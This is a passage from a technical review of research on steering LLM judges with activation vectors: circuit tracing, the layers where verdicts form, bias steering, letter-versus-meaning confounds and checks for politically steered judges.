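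Feldhus and colleagues also translated intermediate activations into words, as if each layer were the last. Between about 50% and 85% of the way through the network, the activations for both rating and yes-or-no prompts translated to words like "confirm", "verify" and "identical". At the end, those for rating prompts translated to digits and those for yes-or-no prompts to words like "true" and "false". This suggests that the model forms a common evaluation and converts it into the requested format in later layers, but the method only shows which words the activations resemble, not how the model uses them.

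### Separating the evaluation from the output format

To find the connections that matter, Feldhus and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same template and length but opposite correct verdicts, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. For each connection from a component S to a component R, they estimated

effect = (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

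where ∇R is the gradient, which measures how much the expected rating changes when R's input changes slightly. If the sender's outputs differ by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1), restoring that connection should raise the rating by about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points.

This estimate is a linear approximation, so it was checked by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the highest-ranked connections to their clean values. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. For comparison, the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections.

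They then traced each task in two formats, a rating and a label. They call the connections common to both formats the "latent evaluator" and the rest "task formatters". For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, they found three attention heads that served both formats (in layers 45, 46 and 47), nine that served only ratings and five that served only labels. The count depends on the method, since a variant of the tracing technique found 31 shared heads for the same task, including the original three.

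Switching off the shared part destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the five models, this removal generally harmed factual knowledge less than switching off an equally large random set of components. In Gemma-3-12B, however, accuracy on clinical questions fell from 79% to 18%, whereas random removals lowered it to about 56%. Steering this model's evaluator could therefore affect its factual knowledge as well as its judgments.

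In the most direct test of the division, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the shared components' activations while a model gave a high rating, then inserted them into a run where the same model was about to answer "No". If these components carry the evaluation in a form that both formats use, the answer should change to "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, it changed in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and in 66% on reviews. In the other four models, it changed in more than half of cases for only 2 of 19 combinations of model and task.

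Feldhus and colleagues conclude that some output stages do not accept the transplanted pattern. They also consider whether the shared components encode the evaluation differently for each format. They cite the common words in the middle layers and steering vectors that work across tasks as evidence against this. But those vectors were derived from ratings and applied to ratings, so they are not evidence that the formats share a code. The division is well supported in Qwen2.5-7B and uncertain in the other models.

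### Steering across tasks and formats

To steer the model, Feldhus and colleagues took the average difference between activations for high and low ratings on one task and added it to the shared components while the model worked on another task. A strength of 1 corresponds to the typical difference between a high-rated and a low-rated text. The table gives average ratings before and after steering at strength 2.

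| Model | Vector from grammar ratings, used on ratings of logical consistency | Vector from yes-or-no similarity labels, used on similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 → 4.94 | 2.86 → 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.87 → 4.96 | 2.94 → 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 → 4.98 | 3.04 → 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 → 4.21 | 3.40 → 2.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.36 → 4.94 | 3.71 → 3.70 |

A steering vector derived from grammar ratings raised ratings of logical consistency in every model, and in Qwen2.5-7B it also raised helpfulness ratings to 4.99. Steering failed across formats, even though the task stayed the same. Ratings barely changed in two models, rose slightly in one, and fell in two when the vector should have raised them.

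Steering that succeeds in moving the rating can also stop the judge from distinguishing good answers from bad ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of the consistency ratings fell from 1.53 to 0.05. Before steering, the model rated sentences that followed from each other very differently from sentences that contradicted each other, but afterwards it gave nearly everything a 5.

A change in ratings could also come from disturbing the network in any direction. Feldhus and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-12B by replacing the vectors with ten sets of random ones of the same length. When they applied vectors from logical consistency to similarity, the real ones raised the average rating from 3.44 to 4.61, while the random ones lowered it to between 1.80 and 2.21. When they applied vectors from grammar to consistency, the real ones raised it from 3.48 to 3.82, while the random ones lowered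 it to between 1.90 and 2.80. So the increase depends on the vector's direction. A decrease is weaker evidence, because random vectors can also lower a rating by a point or more. If a conservative vector lowered a judge's scores for progressive answers, we would need to compare it with random vectors of the same length to tell whether its political content contributed to the drop.

### The depth at which a verdict can be changed

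Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for the layer at which a judge's activations first determine its verdict. They intervened on 41 open judges, mostly in the choice format. They ran each judge on a question with two answers, then again with the answers swapped. At one layer, they copied the residual stream at the last position from the swapped run into the original run, then let the original run continue.

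Suppose a judge prefers the more balanced answer to the border question from the first section, so it prints "B" in the original order and "A" in the reversed order. If the original run prints "A" after the copying, the activations copied at that layer already contained enough information to settle the choice. If it still prints "B", the layer was too early, and later layers brought in the original information from elsewhere in the prompt.

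Mukherjee and Sitaram tried copying activations at ten depths and recorded the earliest at which this changed the verdict for most items. The median across judges was 0.58 of the way through the network, or around layer 18 or 19 in a 32-layer model. Translating the activations directly into a verdict, as if each layer were the last, first gave the right result at a median of 0.91, around layer 29. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, copying changed the verdict earlier in the network than direct translation first worked. The middle layers apparently hold the verdict in a form that later layers can use but that doesn't yet translate directly into output words. The 0.58 figure is approximate because it rests on ten depths and only 8 to 12 items per judge.

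When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the verdict formed later, in the last tenth of the model's layers. This fits the findings for Gemma-3-12B, where the three shared heads also worked on single texts and are in the last three layers.

A verdict that forms late can still respond to steering in earlier layers. Copying activations at the last position transfers only information that has already reached that position, whereas a steering vector adds a new signal that all later layers can process. But the size of the response depends on depth. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a verdict moved by 0.13 per unit of steering strength at 20% of the model's depth, 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%.

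Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for finding important components, would have identified the wrong layers. It calculates how much each component adds directly to the score of the verdict's token, so it misses the 82% of the total effect that passes through other components. Its ranking of components correlated only 0.31 with the ranking Mukherjee and Sitaram got by disabling each one, and it peaked at layer 30 instead of layer 18. Developers should therefore choose a steering layer by intervening on the judge.

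### Decodable, influential and used information

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about information inside a judge. The information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. It has causal influence if changing it changes the verdict. The judge used it if it contributed to the verdict the judge reached without any intervention.

On a benchmark that deliberately makes the worse answer look better, judges' activations contained information about answer quality that their verdicts did not reflect. Fifty judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, averaged over both answer orders, while a probe trained on their activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. Length explains part of the probe's accuracy, because the labels usually favor the shorter answer. With length and eight other surface features removed, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared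 with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

They removed a direction for answer length from the activations, which changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. This showed that the direction influenced the verdicts. Removing it did not make the verdicts more accurate, since their agreement with the human labels was unchanged.

Neither experiment shows that the judges used these particular directions, as Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge. How early a judge's verdict became changeable also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on it.

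The same distinction applies to politics. A probe that separates conservative from progressive answers using a judge's activations shows that the slant is decodable. If adding the probe's direction to those activations changes the judge's scores, the direction can also influence the verdict. But the judge may still have ignored the slant before steering, so successful steering doesn't prove that the unsteered judge was politically biased.

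### Steering with surface biases

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, steered judges along directions for seven surface biases. They altered answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, changing only cues that should not matter. One original answer is that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. Its variants add that 96% or 19% of previous reviewers rated it highly, that it lacks citations, that someone had carefully revised it, or that its author is "a known extremist". Human raters compared original and altered answers for six of the seven cues and found them equivalent in quality.

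The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10. Llama-3.1-8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84. The note about bad reviews lowered this by 1.56 points. The extremist label lowered it by 0.94, or by 2.03 on a benchmark about social stereotypes. Favourable cues mostly had little effect, though good reviews lowered the score by 0.46. The author labels come closest to politics, but they test how a judge reacts to a description of the author, not whether it can evaluate from that author's point of view.

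Xu and colleagues built vectors from pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points. They compared each pair's activations at the last token and tried three ways of getting a vector: a robust average of the differences, the first principal component of the differences, and a classifier's direction. Then they added a vector at one layer while the judge scored an unaltered answer, to see whether the score would move as if the cue were present. They also subtracted it while the judge scored an altered answer, to see whether the score would recover.

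The table gives the largest shifts from steering on unaltered answers in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with another bias's vector covers only four of the biases.

| Bias | Shift from the written cue | Shift from steering | Rank correlation after steering | Shift from another bias's vector | Shift from a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 0.58 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Disreputable author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
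| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Shortened wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | 0.70 | – | 0.19 |
| "Unreviewed" note | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| "Revised" note | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.79 | – | 0.14 |

Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the written cue did. When Xu and colleagues searched for the strongest wording of each cue, steering still moved the scores 45% to 60% farther. Steering also moved them 6 to 11 times as far as random vectors of the same length did. These random vectors had much less effect than the ones in Gemma-3-12B, probably because Xu and colleagues changed one layer while Feldhus and colleagues changed many components at once. Each steering set-up therefore needs its own random control.

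The vectors for other biases produced 39% to 45% of the shift. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the biases share some directions and also have their own. The way they selected the pairs may also explain the shared part. In every pair used for a negative bias, the altered answer had a much lower score, so each vector probably includes a general component for "low score".

Subtracting the vectors also worked, but only partly, so Xu and colleagues' word "restore" is too strong. It removed 62% of the shift caused by missing citations, 61% of that caused by bad reviews and 52% of that caused by the "unreviewed" note. On examples not used to build the vectors, the figures were 54%, 51% and 45%. Having a language model rewrite the altered answer neutrally removed only 9% to 15% of the shift. Like Mukherjee and Sitaram, Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient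 to move the score, not that judges normally rely on them.

### Choosing the steering strength

Xu and colleagues measured shifts by Wasserstein distance. For two equally long lists of scores, this is the average difference between the scores after both lists are sorted and paired in order. The distance can be the same whether a judge becomes stricter or reverses its ranking. Suppose a judge gives four answers 8, 7, 5 and 4. If steering changes these to 6, 5, 3 and 2, the judge has become stricter and the distance is 2. If steering instead changes them to 2, 3, 5 and 6, the judge has reversed its ranking, but the distance is still 2 because both steered lists contain the same scores.

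They therefore chose the strength that gave the largest shift while keeping at least 93% of the outputs valid and the rank correlation between steered and unsteered scores at least as high as it was with the written cue. In the invented example, the first version would meet the correlation limit, with a rank correlation of 1, but the second would not, with −1.

Since stronger steering nearly always produced larger shifts and lower rank correlations, the best strength lay close to the limit. The search doubled the strength until it broke one of the limits, narrowed down that point by repeated halving, and tried random values just below it. This took about 100 runs of the model for each combination of layer, vector and bias. The resulting strengths ranged from 2.19 in layer 7 to 75.75 in layer 31, so a strength that suits one layer and bias is a poor guide to the strength another needs.

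The ranking limit was fairly loose. The written note about bad reviews reduced the rank correlation to 0.51, so steering could reorder the answers almost as much. The strongest vector gave a correlation of 0.58, which means the judge ranked many answers differently. Xu and colleagues had applied the limit on a separate development set, and for two of the six biases the correlation on the test questions fell slightly below it. When they subtracted the vectors and required a correlation of at least 0.85, steering removed 38% to 45% of the shift.

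Five of the six largest shifts came from layer 31, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the sixth came from layer 30. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activations and converts them into token probabilities, so a vector added there can make low digits more likely but can't change how the model evaluates the answer. Steering earlier layers had smaller effects, but these could involve the evaluation itself. For bad reviews, the shift was 1.74 at layer 15 and 1.33 at layer 7, with rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.71.

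### Consequences for a political direction

The three studies don't establish that a judge has a direction for evaluating as a conservative or a progressive. Feldhus and colleagues explicitly leave open how models process highly subjective or culturally biased judgments. Quality and surface biases are also simpler targets than political perspectives. A vector for "good answer" can raise every score and one for "badly reviewed" can lower every score, but a vector for a political perspective has to raise some scores and lower others, depending on what the answers say.

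For this reason, the layer with the largest effect may be the wrong place to add a political vector. At the last layer, a fixed vector pushes every answer's score in much the same way, or pushes every choice toward the same letter. A perspective can interact with the content only if the vector is added before the judge has finished evaluating it. In the choice format, this probably means no later than the middle of the network, since the verdict can already be changed at about 0.58 of the depth. None of the three studies tested this with political perspectives. Reordering or relabeling the answer options can help distinguish a changed evaluation from a push toward one letter.

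A political vector could also pick up a general tendency to score harshly, as the bias vectors probably did. Suppose we subtract the activations of a judge instructed to be progressive from those of a judge instructed to be conservative, using only answers that the conservative judge scored lower. The differences might all be (−2, 1), where the first coordinate represents the score and the second the standpoint. Their average would make the judge harsher as well as more conservative. The steered judge might then look conservative on progressive answers simply because it marks everything down, and such a vector would have little effect in training that compares answers only within a group. If we add as many answers that the conservative judge scored higher, with differences of (2, 1), the average becomes (0, 1) and the harshness cancels out.

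Because a vector built in one format can fail in another, it may be better to build it in the format the judge will use. A vector built from "one-sided" and "not one-sided" labels might not usefully shift scores on a 1-to-10 scale, even if it represents the right perspective.

Limits on how much steering may change a judge's ranking of answers also need adjusting. For a surface bias, any change in the ranking is an error. But a conservative judge and a progressive one should rank answers about border policy differently, so a strict limit on those answers would prevent the intended effect. A developer could apply the limit to answers on which the perspective should make no difference, such as solutions to arithmetic problems, and compare the judge's rankings of political answers with rankings by people who hold the perspective.

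## Whether steering changes the values applied or only the scores and answer options

A judge steered toward conservatism may start to prefer an answer that supports a tax cut. This could be the intended change, in which the judge gives economic freedom more weight than equality. It could also mean that the judge now scores every answer higher, or that it is more likely to print "A" and the tax-cut answer happens to be option A. A single verdict can't show which of these changes occurred, and only the first gives the judge a perspective. The studies that help distinguish them steered models that classified short texts, completed sentences or chose tasks, and none steered a judge toward a political perspective.

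### A toy model of the three changes

The model below is a hypothetical illustration. A judge evaluates two answers to the question "Should the government cut income tax?" The tax-cut answer says yes because people should keep more of what they earn, and the services answer says no because the revenue pays for services that reduce inequality. For each answer, a vector f records how strongly it appeals to economic freedom and to equality, in that order. The vector is (3, 1) for the tax-cut answer and (1, 3) for the services answer.

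A second vector, p, represents the judge's perspective, and a matrix M turns p into weights on the two values. The score is

s = f′Mp

where f′ is f written as a row. Let M have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let p = (1, −0.5), where the second coordinate is the judge's position from left (negative) to right (positive). Then Mp = (0.5, 1.5), so equality counts three times as much as freedom. The tax-cut answer scores 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 3, and the services answer scores 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.

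Steering with v = (0, 1) and α = 1 replaces p by p + αv = (1, 0.5). The weights become (1.5, 0.5), and the scores become 5 and 3. Each score changes by αf′Mv, which depends on the answer's content. The tax cut's score rises by 2, and the score for services falls by 2. An answer that appeals equally to both values, with f = (2, 2), scores 4 before and after steering.

Now suppose that the vector acts only after the judge has evaluated the answers. The activations h₁ and h₂ represent the two finished evaluations, and a linear readout r turns them into scores. If we add αv to both, the difference between the scores is

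r·(h₁ + αv) − r·(h₂ + αv) = r·h₁ − r·h₂

The steering term αr·v adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels in the difference between them. If it equals 2, the tax-cut answer rises from 3 to 5 and the services answer from 5 to 7, and the services answer still wins by 2. In the label format, this can look like a change of perspective. If the judge calls an answer "acceptable" at a score of 4 or higher, the tax-cut answer moves from unacceptable to acceptable, and a developer who tested only answers in favour of tax cuts would conclude that the judge had become more conservative.

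In the choice format, the judge reads both answers and prints a letter. A vector added at the position where it prints that letter shifts the margin for A over B by the same amount on every item. If the tax cut is option A, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2, and a shift of +3 raises it to +1, so the judge chooses the tax cut. If the order is reversed, services become option A and the margin rises from +2 to +5, so the judge prints "A" again and chooses services. Averaged over both orders, the margin in favour of the tax cut is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, the same as without steering.

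| Effect of steering | Scores: tax cut / services | Choice with tax cut as A | Choice with tax cut as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 5 | services | services |
| General rise in approval | 5 / 7 | services | services |
| Pull toward letter A | 3 / 5 | tax cut | services |
| Different weights on values | 5 / 3 | tax cut | tax cut |

When a judge scores two answers separately, a developer can split the effect of steering into two parts. Half the sum of the two score changes measures the general shift, and half their difference measures the effect that depends on content. If steering raises approval generally and both scores rise by 2, the general shift is 2 and the content effect is 0. If steering changes the weights given to different values, so that one score rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, the general shift is 0 and the content effect is 2. The split becomes unreliable near the ends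 of the scale, because an answer that already scores 10 can't score higher.

Theoretical work on language models in general has derived the same constant shift. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, and finds that steering adds a term to the log odds of a concept that doesn't depend on the input. In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), where M(z) doesn't depend on the text being steered, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. In real networks, attention heads multiply vectors from different positions, so they could compute something like f′Mp. Tests are needed to tell whether a given steering vector changes p or only the output.

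### Steering two candidates in opposite directions

One way to avoid the cancellation is to steer the two candidates in opposite directions. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe on the choices Google's Gemma-3-27B made between pairs of tasks it could carry out. They added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's, so the two shifts reinforced each other. Pooled over both task orders, the probability of choosing the task given the added direction was about 0.01 at the most negative steering strength and 0.99 at the most positive. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

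This vector changes which task the model prefers, whatever the task's position. But it doesn't supply a perspective, because a developer using it on a judge would have to decide in advance which candidate gets the positive steering, and would therefore be choosing the winner.

The same study also gives an example of the interaction that a perspective requires. The probe scored 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, each with a response that fulfilled the request. The harmless version scored 4.52 higher with the model's default assistant persona, but the harmful version scored 1.15 higher after a prompt gave the model an evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-encoding model gave the harmless version a higher score in both cases, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. In terms of the toy model, the prompt changed p, and the probe read the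 new scores. A steering vector for a political perspective would also have to change p.

Even in this experiment, the prompt rather than the vector produced the reversal. When Gilg and colleagues tried to steer the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, they saw no comparable effect on its choices.

### Vectors that follow the answer letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether steering follows the meaning of an answer or the letter that labels it. Its main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviour in a context and labels it taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified such cases. The task resembles a judge's label format, but the labels concern social norms rather than politics.

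The researchers built mean-difference vectors from pairs of cases with different labels, using activations taken just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the network. In all of these cases, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector toward "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it represents that meaning, but should still favour C if it represents the letter.

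The table gives the average shifts in log odds, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A shift of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift toward original letter | Shift toward original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
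| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The effect followed the letters more than the meanings in every reassignment. Their shares can be estimated roughly by assuming that letters and meanings make separate contributions that add up. Averaging the three rows in which only two labels trade places then isolates each contribution, because the other averages out over the three pairs of labels. The averages are 3.6 for letters and 0.9 for meanings, which together nearly reproduce the original 4.63. About four fifths of the apparent success therefore came from the letters.

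A larger test also varied the order of the rows and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. The vectors still shifted answers toward the corresponding symbol (Z or 3 in place of C), though less strongly, so the effect didn't come from the option's position in the list. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, since its answers in this test followed the meaning more than the symbol.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the steering vector responsible for its effect on the answer letters. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores, which is the direction in activation space that most increases the preference for one letter over the other. Between 4 and 16 dimensions per model captured most of these gradients. The part of the steering vector within those dimensions had only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters, while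 the rest of the vector kept 1.0%.

The remaining 84.6% of the vector had little effect of any kind. It shifted the probability margin toward the intended meaning by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the full vector. Similarly, when the activations were taken at the end of the description, before the model had seen the options, the pull toward answer letters almost disappeared, along with most of the already small effect on meaning.

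The effect of steering also depended on depth. With vectors of equal length, steering halfway through the network affected choices more through the meanings of the answer options than through their letters, while at three quarters of the depth the letters mattered more in all four models. This fits the earlier finding that judges evaluate the content before converting the result into an output format.

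On Social Chemistry 101, where the models labelled actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect instead followed the meaning more than the letter in all five reassignments. The dataset may not be the reason, because the researchers also steered an earlier layer than on NormBank in three of the four models, and used pairs that contrasted entirely different actions instead of the same action in different contexts. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the average effect again followed the letter more than the meaning, except in Qwen.

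Averaging the vectors computed under each of the six letter assignments can reduce the problem. On NormBank, the averaged vector shifted answers more by meaning than by letter in three of the four models, while a small pull toward letters remained in Mistral-7B. When the models answered with the label words instead of letters, the averaged vector had a larger effect than the original (3.9 against 2.8).

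Yet neither version helped the models rank contexts more accurately. Gao and colleagues checked how often a model ranked the more acceptable context above the less acceptable one, such as the chef's cooking above the engineer's. Steering lowered this accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points across the answer formats, compared with random vectors. As in the cancellation above, a vector that pushes every case toward "expected" leaves their order largely unchanged. Balancing the letters removes the letter effect, but it doesn't make a constant push change how the models weigh the cases.

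A last experiment used published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in two Llama-2 chat models to compare steering's effects on multiple-choice and free answers. Three language-model judges scored the free answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with people's on a sample of 180 (correlation 0.93). The hallucination vector worked in both formats. The refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice answers toward refusal but didn't increase refusals in free answers (−0.13 points). The sycophancy vector didn't work in multiple choice but made free answers more sycophantic (+1.11 points). Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss a real effect or suggest one that doesn't appear in free answers.

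### Vectors that raise or lower every evaluation

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of conservative answers that a judge approves and F the share of progressive ones. With z as the inverse of the normal distribution function,

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

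Suppose a judge approves 69% of conservative answers and 31% of progressive ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1 and a criterion of 0. After steering, it approves 84% and 50%. Its approval of conservative answers has risen by 15 points, but it favours them no more than before, because its sensitivity is still about 1 and only its criterion has moved, to −0.5.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this distinction to steering. It builds a direction from each model's own Yes and No answers, adds it at the last token, and measures how far the criterion moves. The sixteen models had to decide whether to act rather than rate a text's quality, but the same ambiguity arises when a judge labels answers "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

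A vector built from value judgments can have this general effect too. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of phrases that five people had checked. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed by a non-moral norm, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip, or described events that nobody caused, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. The models completed sentences like "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", and the score was the probability of 14 positive words minus that of 14 negative ones.

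The researchers computed a "stance" direction from half of the moral and other normative pairs by subtracting the average activation for the unacceptable versions from the average for the acceptable ones. They added this direction to the last token of the remaining pairs, at three quarters of the model's depth. This raised the scores of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. One step raised the scores of both versions of a pair by 40% to 240% of the difference between them. For example, if comforting the child scores 0.6 and mocking it scores −0.2, a step of 50% of the difference adds 0.4 to both. Mocking then scores 0.2, which counts as approval, but comforting still scores 0.8 more.

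A second direction, the average for moral phrases minus the average for other normative phrases, represented the category of morality. Adding it to sentences ending "is a matter of" raised the probability of words such as "morality" by 6 to 39 percentage points. But when the sentence called for an evaluation and didn't contain the word "morally", adding it lowered the scores of every kind of phrase in every model, and the drop wasn't consistently larger for moral phrases. Liga and colleagues suggest that the direction mostly carried the negative tone of the moral examples, much as a political vector could pick up general harshness.

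The category of an issue still has a small influence on how models evaluate it. In eight smaller models, the researchers removed or replaced another direction, which they had derived from words for morality. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2% to 11% and affected other pairs less or not at all. Adding the category direction, however, didn't selectively strengthen this influence. The models completed short phrases without their usual chat format, so a judge that follows detailed instructions may behave differently.

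### Four checks for a steered judge

The checks below can show whether a vector has changed more than a judge's tendency to give certain scores or pick certain answer options. They don't measure fidelity, because a judge that favours the tax cut in every circumstance could pass them all. Each check needs a comparison with the unsteered judge and with random vectors of the same length.

The political test items should include many on which the unsteered judge favours the side opposite the assigned perspective, because steering can also amplify existing preferences. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B, but it favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, correct or not. A conservative vector with this defect would look successful on items where the judge already favoured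 the conservative side.

1. Swap the order of the two answers. The steered judge should choose the same answer both times, even though its letter has changed. The developer should report the two orders separately before averaging them, since the average conceals a pull toward one letter.

2. Relabel the options without moving them, for example by exchanging A and B or using X and Y. The verdict should follow the content. The unsteered judge must first show that it understands the new labels, as Gao and colleagues required in their test with varied symbols. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) already randomised which letter marked the desired answer when building vectors. That is a sensible precaution, but the remaining letter effect in Mistral-7B shows that it doesn't replace the test.

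3. Use a second format. If the vector comes from choices between two answers, the judge should also score each answer separately or explain in its own words which is better. Agreement across formats is good evidence that the evaluation has changed. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a vector can affect the evaluation in one format and have no effect in another. Statements to agree or disagree with need particular care, since models may tend to agree with whatever they read. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which measured political answers on such a scale, recoded items so that the scale always pointed in the same political direction, and added open-text answers. A steered judge should likewise face statements from both sides, so that a habit of agreeing can't pass for a political position.

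4. Include politically neutral items that use the same scores or labels. Neither their ranking nor their average score should change. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how much this check can reveal. Their Llama model with 1 billion parameters always answered "entailment" when asked whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. A steering vector appeared to repair this completely when they applied it only to the contradictions. When they also applied it to entailments, accuracy on these fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector mostly pushed the model toward the word "contradiction". A test on general-knowledge questions would have missed the problem, since the answers don't use that label. For a judge that labels political answers "one-sided", the neutral items should therefore include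 texts that it can also label "one-sided" or "not one-sided", such as reviews of a kitchen appliance.

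## How well prompted judges hold an assigned perspective

Steering a judge takes more work than prompting it, so steering is worthwhile only if it works better. Researchers have tested prompted models on judging tasks such as labelling posts as hateful, rating headlines and comments, and choosing the answer a particular user would prefer. A political or demographic description in the prompt usually changes the verdicts, but the evidence is much less favourable on whether the new verdicts match those of the people described.

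### Political personas and hate-speech labels

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, studied how political personas, which are short descriptions of a person for the model to play, affect the labelling of harmful content. They had six open models answer the 62-item Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 machine-written personas. The answers placed every persona on a left-right economic axis and an authoritarian-libertarian social axis. For each model, the researchers picked 400 extreme personas, either 100 from each corner of the compass or 200 from each end of the economic axis, and had the model label the same posts once as each persona.

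Personas changed the accuracy of the three text-only models by at most 1.3 percentage points on 10,000 general posts. The other three models also read images, and one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 64% to 57% on hateful memes, though the researchers describe the effect as negligible for all six models.

The personas changed how readily the models labeled posts hateful. Llama-3.1-70B labeled 36.7% of the general posts hateful when it played left-libertarian personas and 31.5% when it played right-authoritarian ones. The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts that attack political groups, all labeled hateful in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of these posts that each model flagged with left-wing and right-wing personas.

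| Target of the attack | Llama-3.1-8B: left / right | Qwen2.5-32B: left / right | Llama-3.1-70B: left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 41.4 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 63.1 / 75.9 |

In the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts whatever the target, while in the two larger models each side was more sensitive to attacks on its own side. Llama-3.1-8B's left-wing personas flagged attacks on liberals 18.5 points more often than its right-wing personas did, and attacks on conservatives 14.2 points more often. As in the previous section, half the sum of these gaps gives the general shift, and half their difference gives the effect that depends on content. The general shift was about 16 points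 and the content effect about 2, so the left-wing personas were mostly just stricter. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were 18.6 and −7.7, which gives a general shift of about 5 points and a content effect of about 13.

This is good evidence that a prompt can make a large model's verdicts depend on whom a post attacks. It is weaker evidence about model size, because only two of the three text-only models belong to the same family. Because it compares the two camps with each other, it also doesn't show whether a persona makes a model more sensitive to attacks on its own side or more tolerant of attacks on the other.

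No actual left-wing or right-wing people labelled the posts for comparison, so these results show a shift in the judges' labels but not how faithfully the judges represented either perspective. The researchers also chose extreme personas to maximise the contrast, so ordinary ones would probably differ less. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also lacks a human comparison. It had models play jurors with ideology scores from −5 (strongly conservative) to 5 (strongly liberal). Conservative jurors gave higher severity scores than neutral ones, and liberal jurors gave lower scores, but without verdicts from real jurors, we can't tell whether these differences are realistic.

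### When agreement between personas is a good sign

Civelli and colleagues also measured how closely the labels from two personas agreed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical labels and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For Llama-3.1-70B on general hate speech, kappa was 0.88 between personas in the same camp and 0.84 between personas in different camps. On the political posts, the figures were 0.58 and 0.41.

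They conclude that larger models hold ideological groups together more strongly. But on the political posts, agreement within a camp was lower in the larger models, at 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-70B. Agreement between camps fell more, from 0.56 to 0.41, so the largest model still separated the camps most clearly.

This variation isn't necessarily inconsistency. Two left-wing personas may differ in occupation, interests and background, and could reasonably disagree about a post. To measure consistency properly, a developer would have to reword one persona's description without changing its content.

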